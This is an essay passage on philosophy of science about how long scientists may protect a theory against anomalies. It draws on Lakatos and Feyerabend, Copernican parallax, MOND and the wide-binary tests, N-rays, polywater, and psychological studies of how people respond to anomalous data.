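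He also thinks that Bayesian reasoning can help scientists decide whether to keep working on a theory. They can estimate the probability that someone will explain an anomaly within the existing programme, and lower it as attempts fail. Suppose a physicist is initially 80 per cent sure that such an explanation exists, and that each year of work has a 30 per cent chance of finding it if it does. After five years without success, the physicist should be about 40 per cent sure, and after ten years about 10 per cent. Whether 10 per cent justifies another year depends on what the work costs and how valuable success would be, so a theory can be worth pursuing long after it has become improbable.

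## How long a theory may be protected

Astronomers took almost three hundred years to measure an effect that Copernican astronomy predicted. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth circles the Sun once a year. If it does, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, because astronomers see them from different sides of the orbit. Nobody measured this shift, called parallax, until Friedrich Bessel did so for the star 61 Cygni in 1838.

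Copernicus answered that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible. He was right, but no one could test this for a long time, and his answer led to a difficulty that some astronomers thought worse than the missing parallax.

### Tycho's giant stars

To the naked eye, bright stars look like small discs. Tycho Brahe (1546–1601), the most accurate observer before the telescope, measured their widths. He put a typical star of the first magnitude, the brightest class, at 2 arcminutes, about a fifteenth of the width of the Moon (Graney 2011, *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*).

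Let p be the angle by which a star shifts between opposite sides of the Earth's orbit, and θ the star's apparent diameter. If the distance from the Earth to the Sun is 1, the orbit is 2 wide and the star's distance is 2/p, with p in radians. Its real diameter is then

D = 2θ/p.

A star whose disc is as wide as its yearly shift must therefore be as wide as the Earth's orbit. Tycho could fix a star's position to about 1′ and saw no shift, so p could be at most 1′. A first-magnitude star then had to be nearly 7,000 times as far away as the Sun and at least twice as wide as the Earth's orbit. In Tycho's own system, the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the planets circle the Sun. This system predicts no parallax, so the stars could lie just beyond Saturn and be of ordinary size. The table, calculated from Graney's figures, compares the two.

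| Magnitude | Apparent diameter | Diameter in Tycho's system (Sun = 1) | Least diameter in Copernicus's system (Sun = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2′ | 0.8 | 443 |
| Third | 1′5″ | 0.4 | 240 |
| Sixth | 20″ | 0.1 | 74 |

If Copernicus was right, every visible star had to be far larger than the Sun. *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019) notes that Christiaan Huygens called this Tycho Brahe's principal argument against Copernicus. The German Copernican Christoph Rothmann replied that even enormous stars were nothing compared with an infinite God. Johannes Kepler pointed out that the stars would have to move at incredible speed if they circled the Earth every day. Neither reply reduced the sizes that the theory implied. In 1651 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli reviewed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus and counted the sizes of the stars among the few decisive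 ones.

The telescope did not help at first. It showed stars as discs about a sixth as wide as Tycho's, but it also let Riccioli detect shifts about a sixth as large, and he still found none. The ratio of disc width to shift (θ/p), and so the calculated size of the stars, stayed the same. According to *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (2010), Galileo did not regard stars as points either.

The argument failed because both sides accepted a mistaken auxiliary assumption, that the disc is the body of the star. Light spreads as it passes through a small opening, so a telescope turns a point of light into a disc, and the eye also blurs points. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks had watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades and seen the stars vanish all at once. A real disc 1′ wide would have taken about two minutes to disappear. *Of Mites and Men* (2018) dates the publication of this observation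 to a decade after Riccioli's book. By the early eighteenth century Edmond Halley was calling the discs an "Optick Fallacy". The bright star Vega is about 0.003″ across, tens of thousands of times smaller than Tycho's figure. The full shift of 61 Cygni is about 0.6″, a hundredth of the smallest shift Tycho could detect.

Riccioli could still use the objection 108 years after Copernicus's book, so a rule that gave a theory even a hundred years to answer its critics would have ended Copernican astronomy. Limiting the time a theory can go without progress is fairer to Lakatos. By his original definition of progress, Copernican astronomy made none for 67 years, until Galileo observed the phases of Venus in 1610. Those phases fitted Tycho's system equally well. Direct evidence that the Earth moves came only in the 1720s. James Bradley was looking for parallax when he found a different yearly shift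 in the stars' apparent positions, of up to 20″ either way, which the Earth's speed and the speed of light together explain.

Waiting took few resources in this case. Graney cites an estimate of perhaps fifteen identifiable Copernicans in Tycho's time, and they needed no great observatory of their own. The case shows that a time limit can be a serious mistake, but not how often waiting is worthwhile.

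### Feyerabend's dilemma

Lakatos wanted scientists to shelter a new research programme and to prefer progressive programmes to degenerating ones. He did not say how long a programme may degenerate before they should drop it. His friend Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher, turned this omission into an argument against the whole method, best known from his book *Against Method* (1975). It runs as follows:

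1. Some programmes degenerate for a long time and then recover.
2. A standard can guide scientists only if they know when to apply it, so Lakatos's standard needs a time limit.
3. Any limit will condemn some programmes that would have recovered. Lakatos rejected naive falsificationism because it condemned good science in the same way.
4. Without a limit, the supporters of a failing programme can always say that its recovery lies ahead, so the standard forbids nothing.

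Lakatos's standard is therefore either open to his own objection or empty. Feyerabend concluded that the only rule that never excludes good science is "anything goes". He thought anyone who insists on a universal rule must end up with this one, but he did not recommend it.

The third premise is true, but it proves less than Feyerabend wanted, because two rules can make the same kind of mistake at very different rates. Suppose that 20 of every 100 degenerating programmes are right, and that each of these has a 5 per cent chance of recovering in any year. A limit of 20 years would lose about 7 of the 20, and a limit of 50 years between 1 and 2. The longer limit saves five or six right programmes, but it also keeps the 80 wrong ones going for another 30 years, which adds 2,400 programme-years of fruitless work, or more than 400 for each programme saved. A theorist working alone can reasonably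 get a longer limit than a laboratory with a thousand staff, because each extra year costs much less. Feyerabend does show that no single limit can be right for every science, and Lakatos had no better alternative.

### Appraisal without advice

Lakatos answered that critics had confused appraisal with advice. He was judging programmes on their record so far, not telling scientists what to work on. In his view, they may stick to a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, provided that they admit its failures in public. He wrote that it is rational to play a risky game and that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk".

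The requirement to be candid is a real one, and people often break it, but it seems to let researchers who meet it pursue any research at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops Feyerabend's comparison of such a rule to a police force that may call people criminals but may never arrest them.

Lakatos did not keep to the distinction himself. On the same page he wrote that journal editors should refuse papers by scientists who persist, because he expected the papers mostly to reassert their position or explain away contrary evidence. He also wrote that foundations should refuse them money. This is advice, so it brings back the other half of the dilemma. Scientists who may continue only in private and unpaid have little freedom. Lykoudis worked under such conditions when he treated ulcers with antibiotics, whereas a foundation funded du Toit's work on continental drift.

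Lakatos died in 1974 without publishing a full reply to Feyerabend. In their Encyclopedia entry, Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden report that his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain cheerful threats to demolish him but no counterargument.

### Advice to a community

Musgrave thought a methodology should give advice to the scientific community rather than to each scientist. The community should put most of its effort into progressive programmes, but this does not oblige any particular scientist to leave a degenerating one, and the community may be better off if a few stay. Kitcher, in his argument about dividing scientists between two methods, and Zollman, in his simulations of doctors, later gave similar reasons for keeping a minority at work on the less promising option.

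This removes much of the force of Feyerabend's dilemma, since the standard now forbids putting most resources into a failing programme without condemning every programme that might recover. But it leaves open how large the minority should be and which failing programmes it should work on, when there are always far more than anyone can support. A community also has no budget of its own. Its funders decide on one application at a time, and each needs to know whether this applicant should be part of the minority.

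Musgrave also offered a deductive argument, against Lakatos and Worrall, that methodologies should give advice. A discussion note, *Musgrave's “Appraisals and Advice”* (1978), questions each of the argument's premises, although its author did not accept the opposite conclusion either and said that a victory over Musgrave would be Pyrrhic. The Encyclopedia entry that Musgrave and Pigden revised in June 2026 mentions his attempt but calls the problem still open.

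### Separating pursuit from acceptance

In 1977 the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, as *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* recounts. Feyerabend's second premise looks different given this distinction, because acceptance needs no time limit. Scientists can accept whichever theory has the better record today and change their minds next year if the record changes, and revising an opinion does little harm. Lakatos's scores are useful for deciding what to accept, and they do rule out believing the programme with the worse record. An astronomer in 1600 could reasonably have declined to believe Copernicus and still have spent years calculating planetary orbits using his system.

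Whether a theory is worth pursuing depends on its prospects as well as its record. A theory with serious anomalies may be worth working on if someone has a definite plan for dealing with them, or if an inexpensive test is within reach. But the money and years spent on a theory cannot be recovered, so researchers still have to decide when to stop. Hartmann's suggestion helps somewhat, because a physicist who lowers the estimated chance of success after each failure can reduce the effort gradually instead of waiting for a deadline. The estimate is still a guess, however. *Rationally warranted promise*, a recent attempt to say what makes a theory worth pursuing, builds on Laudan's distinction and presents its proposals as a programme for later work rather than a finished method.

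### A verdict that aged badly

Lakatos's student Peter Urbach provided an unintended test of the method in 1974. Psychologists disagreed about why some groups score higher on average than others on IQ tests. One research programme attributed the differences to environment, such as schooling and upbringing, and its rival attributed them to heredity. Urbach applied Lakatos's criteria, with Lakatos's active encouragement, and concluded that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with the hereditarian one.

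Thirteen years later James Flynn published data from 14 countries showing that average IQ scores had risen by 5 to 25 points in a single generation. The higher-scoring groups were the children or grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so heredity could not explain the gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the supposedly degenerating programme moved into the lead, and calls the episode at least a bit embarrassing for the method.

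The Flynn effect showed that environmental causes can produce differences between groups as large as many of those in dispute, but it did not by itself explain any particular difference between groups living at the same time. Environmentalists had not predicted the gains in test scores, which Flynn found in old records, so by Lakatos's strict standard it is debatable how much credit their programme should get.

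Urbach's defenders can say that he scored the record of 1974 correctly and that the record then changed, as the method allows. But some of the relevant evidence was already in print. In 1948 the psychologist Read Tuddenham had reported that American soldiers of the Second World War scored far above those of the First on intelligence tests. If foundations had followed Lakatos's instructions, they would have stopped funding research on environmental causes shortly before it was needed. Urbach's verdict did no such harm because people were free to ignore it, which is a good reason to use the criteria to assess a theory's past and not to forecast its future.

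### Dark matter or a different law

The stars and gas in the outer parts of spiral galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. If a galaxy's visible mass M lies mostly near its centre, Newton's theory gives the orbital speed v at distance r as v² = GM/r, so the speed should fall with distance, but it levels off. Most physicists infer that galaxies sit in large haloes of dark matter, an unknown kind of matter that emits no light. In the standard model of cosmology, dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of all matter.

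In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. In his theory, modified Newtonian dynamics or MOND, gravity departs from Newton's law when accelerations are far below a new constant, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. If the Newtonian acceleration is g, the real one becomes √(g × a₀). For a circular orbit far from the centre this gives

v²/r = √(GMa₀)/r, and therefore v⁴ = GMa₀.

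The distance cancels out, so the speed stays constant. The speed should level off at about 200 km per second in a galaxy with the mass of 100 billion Suns, and at half that speed in a galaxy with a sixteenth of the mass.

Milgrom built the theory to produce constant speeds, so they do not count as a novel prediction. The exact relation between mass and speed is better evidence. So is the finding that each bump in a galaxy's distribution of light has a matching feature in its rotation speeds, even in galaxies where dark matter should outweigh everything visible. Duerr and Wolf criticize MOND in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, but they grant that on the scale of galaxies its predictions can fairly be called better than those of the standard model.

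The table compares the two on the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Dark matter | MOND |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of galaxies | Fits, but astronomers usually infer the halo from the motions | Predicts the speeds from visible matter |
| Clusters of galaxies | Fits | Still leaves roughly half the mass unexplained |
| Radiation left over from the early universe | Fits in great detail | The original theory predicts nothing; one extension fits |
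| Laboratory searches | No confirmed particle | Needs no particle |

The astrophysicist David Merritt argued in *A Philosophical Approach to MOND* (2020) that MOND, Milgrom's theory, is progressive by Lakatos's standard and the rival dark matter programme is not. MOND made risky predictions about galaxies that nobody had yet measured well, particularly very faint ones, and observers later confirmed the predictions. Supporters of dark matter explained the same regularities afterwards by adjusting their account of how galaxies form, which is close to Lakatos's description of a degenerating programme.

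Duerr and Wolf reject this verdict and argue that MOND does badly by the standards of Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan. They also call it severely ad hoc in the philosopher Samuel Schindler's sense, meaning that it fits poorly with accepted theories and facts. Nothing else in physics gives a reason for the constant a₀ or for the function that joins MOND to Newton's law, and theorists may choose that function fairly freely. Dark matter needs no new law of gravity and accounts for several independent kinds of observation.

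A poor fit with well-supported theories is a good reason not to accept MOND, but a much weaker reason not to work on it. Bohr's atom also fitted badly with accepted physics in 1913. MOND is not an ad hoc change by the usual definition, because it has many testable consequences.

The history of MOND's extensions is more damaging. Milgrom's formula doesn't cover the bending of light or the early universe, so theorists had to embed it in a relativistic theory. The best-known attempt, TeVeS, conflicted with a 2017 observation that gravitational waves and light travel at practically the same speed. A newer theory, RMOND, agrees with that result and with the radiation from the early universe, and Duerr and Wolf describe it as the main extension that no one has falsified. But its inventors designed it to meet both requirements, so neither counts as a novel prediction.

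Merritt is therefore largely right about galaxies, and Duerr and Wolf about cosmology. By Lakatos's definition, MOND has not falsified the standard model, because it does not explain everything the standard model explains. But the standard model does not fully explain MOND's successes, and its supporters have a lot of room to protect it. They can answer each failed search for a dark matter particle by proposing one that interacts more weakly or has a different mass. Astronomers did something similar when they proposed a swarm of small bodies in place of Vulcan.

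### Wide binary stars

Pairs of stars that orbit each other at great distances offer a test that does not depend on dark matter. Two stars with a combined mass equal to the Sun's reach the acceleration a₀ when they are about 7,000 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, according to *Distributions of wide binary stars in theory and in Gaia data* (2025). *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025) notes that dark matter makes up only about one part in 100,000 of the mass within such an orbit, so a dark matter halo cannot be the reason if the stars move too fast.

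MOND predicts a modest effect, because the pull of the whole Milky Way weakens it. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) gives gravity 35 to 40 per cent stronger than in Newton's theory, which raises orbital speeds by up to 18 per cent. For two stars 10,000 astronomical units apart with a combined mass of 1.4 solar masses, Newton's theory gives a circular speed of 352 metres per second and MOND gives about 415.

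The European satellite Gaia has measured enough pairs of stars to look for this difference, and astronomers have reached opposite conclusions from the same catalogue. In 2023 Kyu-Hyun Chae reported that gravity in widely separated pairs was 1.43 ± 0.06 times as strong as Newton's law predicts. Xavier Hernandez and colleagues found a similar boost, but Indranil Banik and colleagues found that Newton's law fitted better.

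The groups still disagree in more recent work. In a later part of the series on Gaia's pairs, Makarov (2025) found no sign of MOND in 103,169 pairs. In February 2026, *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026), by S. A. Cookson and colleagues, reported no evidence for MOND after stricter checks on the data. In March, *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) reached the same conclusion by modelling the stars' motions in three dimensions. In July, Chae and Yoon (2026), in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, again reported the anomaly, at more than five standard errors.

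Much of the disagreement concerns two auxiliary assumptions, one of which is about hidden companions. Many apparent pairs contain a third star too close to its neighbour for Gaia to separate, and its pull changes the measured speed just as stronger gravity would. Chae and Yoon estimate the share of such systems from pairs that orbit closer together, for which MOND and Newtonian gravity give the same predictions, and fault an opposing study for not doing this reliably. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* argues that hidden companions, combined with the shapes of the orbits, can produce a false signal of MOND.

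The other assumption is about which measurements to discard. Banik's group divided each pair's speed by the Newtonian circular speed and usually rejected the pair if the uncertainty in this ratio was above 0.1. But that uncertainty comes partly from the stars' masses, and this part grows with the ratio itself. The pair above has an error of 35 metres per second in its speed and 6.8 per cent in its mass. If its ratio is 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.0998 and the pair is kept, but at a ratio of 0.6 the uncertainty is 0.101 and the pair is rejected. The rule can therefore remove fast pairs and keep slow ones, which would hide a real boost. Chae and Yoon show this with simulated stars that obey Newton's law. They add that Cookson's sample had only 61 pairs in the range where MOND matters, and that a sample eight times as large shows the anomaly at more than three standard errors.

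Their criticism of the rule is sound, since it does not depend on which theory is true, but it does not explain every contrary result. Chae and Yoon dismiss Makarov because he left out both hidden companions and the pull of the Milky Way, but the three-dimensional study needs a separate answer. Researchers have already disagreed once over three-dimensional data. In 2025, one group obtained precise velocities for 32 pairs and found them broadly consistent with Newton's theory. Chae reanalysed the same pairs and found that gravity in those with low accelerations was about 1.6 times as strong as Newton's theory predicts.

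A confirmed boost would show that the standard law of gravity fails, whatever role dark matter plays elsewhere. Confirming that there is no boost would count heavily against the versions of MOND that predict one of 18 per cent, though supporters might turn to a version that changes inertia instead of gravity. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* sets out a procedure for analysing Gaia's fourth data release, fixed before the release so that neither side can choose its assumptions after seeing the answer. Such a test takes few resources and either result would matter a great deal, so until there is a clear result, there is a good case for continuing to pursue MOND, but not for accepting it over the standard model.

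## How scientists respond to anomalies in general

Supporters of MOND, like others who defend a theory against contrary evidence, can cite Copernicus, and their critics can cite the search for Vulcan. Neither example shows how often scientists keep such theories or how often the theories turn out to be right. The textbook chapter *The Laws of Scientific Change*, from eCampusOntario, says that scientific communities often show remarkable tolerance towards anomalies, and it uses Mercury's orbit as its example. Since the 1970s, psychologists, historians and philosophers have looked for broader evidence.

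### The selection problem

A list of well-known cases in which scientists kept a theory despite contrary evidence contains too many successes. The theories that proved right are now in the textbooks, while people have mostly forgotten the ones whose supporters held out and were wrong.

In the table's invented example, scientists in two fields keep some theories despite serious anomalies. Later writers remember 90 per cent of the theories that prove right and 5 per cent of those that prove wrong.

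| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and right | 20 | 20 |
| Kept and wrong | 20 | 180 |
| True success rate | 50% | 10% |
| Right theories remembered | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong theories remembered | 1 | 9 |
| Apparent success rate | 95% | 67% |

A history that included only the successes would contain 18 cases from each field, although keeping a theory succeeded five times as often in Field A. Adding the remembered failures helps only a little, because Field B's success rate would still appear to be two in three when it is really one in ten. To correct this estimate, a historian would have to know how many failures are missing.

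### N-rays and polywater

N-rays and polywater are two failures that people do remember. In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation and named it after his city. He detected N-rays by judging by eye, in a dark room, whether a spark or a faintly glowing screen had brightened slightly. Dozens of researchers, most of them French, reported the effect too. Many physicists in Britain and Germany saw nothing, and Blondlot's supporters replied that an observer needed practice and sensitive eyes. This auxiliary assumption could explain away any failure to see the rays.

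In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. Blondlot believed that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and he was measuring where its parts fell. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and Blondlot's measurements stayed the same. Wood described this in *Nature* about eighteen months after Blondlot first announced the rays. Most physicists outside France then lost interest, but Blondlot never stopped believing in the rays.

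In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet chemist, found that vapour condensing in very thin glass tubes formed a liquid thicker and denser than ordinary water. Boris Deryagin's laboratory in Moscow took up the work, and by the end of the decade many Western chemists had joined in. In 1969 an American group proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, and the substance became known as polywater. Critics suspected dissolved impurities, but the samples were so small that they were difficult to analyse, and supporters answered that they had prepared them carefully. From 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto, at Bell Laboratories, found heavy contamination in such samples, and Rousseau showed that human sweat had a very similar infrared spectrum. Deryagin conceded the point in 1973, about a decade after the work began.

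The supporters' replies resembled ones that proved correct in other cases. Sudarshan and Marshak also said that experiments against their theory must be wrong, and the defenders of Avogadro's hypothesis also blamed something unnoticed in the sample. Both disputes over the supporters' claims ended when evidence showed what the supporters had really been observing, which repeated failures to find the effect had not shown.

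Even these two failures are a selected sample, because writers retell them for the missing prism and the sweat. They are less likely to write about a theory that faded as its last few supporters retired.

### Testing claims about theory change

In the 1980s the American philosopher Larry Laudan and his colleagues tried to replace examples with tests. Laudan, in *Scientific Change*, a long paper of 1986 with seven co-authors, broke the theories of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and others into separate claims. The paper used "guiding assumptions" as a neutral term for what Kuhn called paradigms and Lakatos called research programmes. Several of the claims concern anomalies:

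- Empirical difficulties are never enough to make scientists reject a theory.
- Scientists never reject a set of guiding assumptions unless an alternative is available.
- They ignore difficulties as long as the assumptions go on successfully anticipating novel phenomena.
- They often introduce untestable hypotheses to save the assumptions.

*Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan, 1988) reports the results of a project in which historians and philosophers each compared a historical episode with the relevant claims about science. The episodes included Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether and the fortunes of the vortex theory of motion after 1687. McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, counts about 250 claims, of which the project commissioned tests of 32. The book's editors concluded that large-scale guiding assumptions exist and matter in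 the physical sciences. But they found no basis for the claims that novel predictions are especially important and that anomalies are insignificant. These last two findings count against Lakatos's description of science.

It is doubtful how much these case studies count as evidence. McAllister objects that nearly all the claims being tested are about how strongly two things are correlated, which a few case studies cannot measure, and that an author can always choose a case that fits. He prefers studies such as one by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, who tested the idea that younger scientists accept new theories more readily. They recorded the ages of 67 British scientists and when each accepted evolution. Those who accepted it by 1869 were on average 39.6 years old when Darwin's *Origin* appeared, and those who did not were 48.1. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation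 in acceptance. A similar study of anomalies would count how many failed predictions in a large sample led scientists to reject the theory.

The sample was also narrow. Perry (2022) points out in a course handout, *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, that all the cases came from the physical sciences and that a single author handled each one.

### Rejection without a rival

A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens. Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, uses one against the claim that scientists reject a view only when they accept another. The Scottish physicist David Brewster thought that the many dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight appeared because gases in the Sun's atmosphere absorbed some of the light. In 1835 James Forbes, an Edinburgh physicist, saw how to test this. If Brewster was right, light from the edge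 of the Sun's disc should have broader and more numerous dark lines than light from the centre, because it would cross more of the atmosphere.

The expected difference was large. If the atmosphere is a shell of thickness h around a sphere of radius R, light from the centre of the disc crosses a distance h, and light that just grazes the edge of the sphere crosses

√(2Rh + h²).

For a shell one hundredth as thick as the radius, this is 14 times as far. During an eclipse in 1836, Forbes compared the lines and found no difference. He concluded that the absorption theory was mistaken, and other scientists agreed. Brewster repeated the work and accepted that nobody could explain the lines satisfactorily.

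Kline tells the story to show that scientists can drop an idea with nothing to put in its place. They also clearly dropped this one too early, since Gustav Kirchhoff explained the lines in 1859 by absorption in the Sun's atmosphere. Forbes had wrongly assumed that all the light starts from one sharp surface. The light we see at the edge comes from higher in the Sun's atmosphere, so it crosses about as much absorbing gas as light from the centre. Kirchhoff's evidence came from flames, salts and a prism, so chemists or physicists who had kept the idea might well have found that evidence sooner. Few popular histories mention the episode, which suggests that premature abandonments can be forgotten too.

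Kline admits that Kuhn's defenders could dismiss this as a hypothesis rather than a theory, so he adds Maxwell's difficulty with the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. In this theory, the ratio of a gas's specific heat at constant pressure to its specific heat at constant volume is 1 + 2/f, where f is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. The measured ratio for air is about 1.4, so f should be 5. But molecules that can vibrate internally have more ways of moving, so the predicted ratio is too low. Maxwell tried various internal structures for the molecules, and by Kline's account he concluded that the theory was mistaken and beyond repair.

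Maxwell may have stopped accepting the kinetic theory of gases, but he continued to pursue it, publishing on it until 1879, the year he died. The anomaly arose from the false background assumption that ordinary mechanics holds inside molecules. Quantum theory later explained why some molecular motions take up almost no energy at ordinary temperatures.

### Seven ways to respond

In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, the psychologists Chinn and Brewer (1992) distinguish seven ways people respond to a result that contradicts their theory, based on whether they accept the result, whether they explain it, and whether they change the theory.

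| Response | Accept the result? | Explain it? | Change the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | After thermodynamics developed, reports that hot water can freeze faster than cold vanished from the scientific literature |
| Reject | No | Yes, as an error | No | Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft dismissed each other's data on the electron's charge |
| Exclude | Yes, or undecided | No | No | Physicists treated the jiggling of tiny particles in water as another field's problem |
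| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | André-Marie Ampère left one of his own experiments unexplained for over two years |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Geologists attributed iridium in a clay layer to seepage, not a meteorite |
| Change the periphery | Yes | Yes | Only less central parts | An opponent of Galileo put the Moon's mountains inside a transparent crystal sphere |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | Yes, including central parts | Chemists gave up phlogiston for Lavoisier's oxygen |

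The classification improves on a simple choice between keeping and rejecting a theory, but it does not show which response is reasonable. Millikan and Ehrenhaft both rejected contrary data on methodological grounds, but Millikan was right that charge comes in equal units and Ehrenhaft was wrong. One example of each response also does not show how common that response is.

In *Scientists' Responses to Anomalous Data*, Brewer and Chinn (1994) acknowledge that much of the psychological research was done on students and children rather than scientists. According to Trickett, Watkins and Trafton in *How Novices Reason About Anomalies*, earlier studies also lacked an experimental comparison between anomalous and ordinary results.

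### Unexpected results in the laboratory

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, where researchers presented new results to their colleagues, and recorded the discussions. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 of these meetings, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results.

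More than half of the results (223) were inconsistent with what the scientists had predicted. At first they blamed the method for 196 of these (88 per cent), suspecting, for example, a wrong incubation temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They followed up 154 of the inconsistent results, and 84 occurred again. They then offered theoretical explanations for 51 of these (61 per cent) and still blamed the method for the other 33.

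In interviews the scientists said that they blamed the method first because they knew how often methods go wrong. Their own results partly support this. Seventy of the 154 results did not recur. If those were all errors, and the scientists were right to blame the method for the 33 as well, the method was at fault in 103 of the 154 cases, or 67 per cent. Suspecting the method first would then be sensible, though somewhat overconfident. The estimate is rough, because some follow-ups used modified methods and a real effect can fail to appear a second time.

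These laboratories paid attention to contrary results. *Use of Unexpected Findings*, a thesis Dunbar supervised, found that researchers reasoned more about unexpected results than about expected ones and produced more hypotheses about them. But most of the 223 results were not yet anomalies in the strict sense, since nobody had accepted them. The scientists' response was close to Popper's own advice to wait until an effect is reproducible. A strict falsificationist could object only to their handling of the 33 repeated results that they still attributed to method.

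Fugelsang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 volunteers. In each of six rounds, a volunteer first read a text that made it plausible that a red pill could improve mood, made it implausible, or was neutral. The volunteer then saw 40 cases in which the pill was either strongly or weakly linked to happiness, and rated how likely it was to be the cause. The rounds covered every combination of text and link strength. On a scale of 1 to 5, ratings were 2.0 points higher for a strong link than for a weak one when the mechanism was plausible, but only 1.3 points higher when it was implausible. The gap between these two effects was clear after 10, 20 and 30 cases but no longer statistically significant after 40. Like the biologists, the volunteers gave more weight to unexpected evidence as it accumulated.

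### An artificial world

In the laboratories, nobody yet knew which theories were right. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney avoided this problem in the late 1970s by inventing the laws that students had to discover. The students fired particles across a computer screen containing shapes of different brightness, and tried to work out what affected the particles' motion. In the first experiment, published in 1977, the opening display suggested a wrong hypothesis about shape. The students mostly chose tests they expected to confirm their hypothesis, even when the experimenters told them to try to refute it. Those who got a result that clearly contradicted the hypothesis usually gave it up.

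That was the right decision in a simple world. In a more complicated one, which the same researchers described in 1978, some people dropped hypotheses that were partly correct. Suppose that both brightness and size affect a particle's path, but someone thinks only brightness does. A large, dim shape may then produce a contrary result. Someone who abandons the whole hypothesis loses the true part about brightness, but may discover that size matters too by keeping it for a while.

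Tweney later argued that the English physicist Michael Faraday benefited from a strategy of "confirm early, disconfirm late". A researcher using this strategy first looks for results that support a new idea, and tries hard to refute it only once it is better developed. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn mention this argument but describe the historical case studies of how scientists respond to anomalies as mixed.

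The artificial world had no faulty instruments or contaminated samples, so a contrary result always meant that the hypothesis was at least partly wrong. The students never had to consider experimental error, which Dunbar's biologists usually considered first. The experiments show that a partly true idea can be worth keeping even when the data are perfect, but they do not show how often this happens in research.

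### Whether tolerance pays

The laboratory study gives the best figures on how often scientists tolerate anomalies. It suggests that they very often doubt an isolated contrary result and much less often dismiss one that recurs. But it covered only three successful laboratories in molecular biology, where researchers can repeat many experiments in weeks, so it cannot represent science as a whole. Nobody has comparable figures for accepted anomalies that last for decades, such as the one in Mercury's orbit. The case studies show only that scientists tolerate some of these, though Kuhn may be right that every theory has them.

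Evidence that scientists tolerate anomalies does not show that doing so helps them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* discusses how a description of what scientists have done can show what they ought to do. History can help answer this by showing which methods achieve a given aim, but this requires a comparison. Dunbar had no matched group of laboratories that changed their theories at the first contrary result, and the meetings do not show which explanations eventually proved correct. Even a high success rate among kept theories would not show that keeping them helped much, since scientists who dropped the same theories might have returned to them within a year. The benefit to a whole field may also differ from the benefit to one laboratory, as in Zollman's model, where a few stubborn agents can save an option that everyone else has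 given up.

A fair test would start from a list of anomalies recorded as they arose, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers would record who kept working on each theory, who stopped and what the work required, then compare the results years later. They could use Dunbar's method to collect such records in molecular biology fairly quickly, but following a dispute as slow as the one over stellar parallax would have taken almost three centuries.
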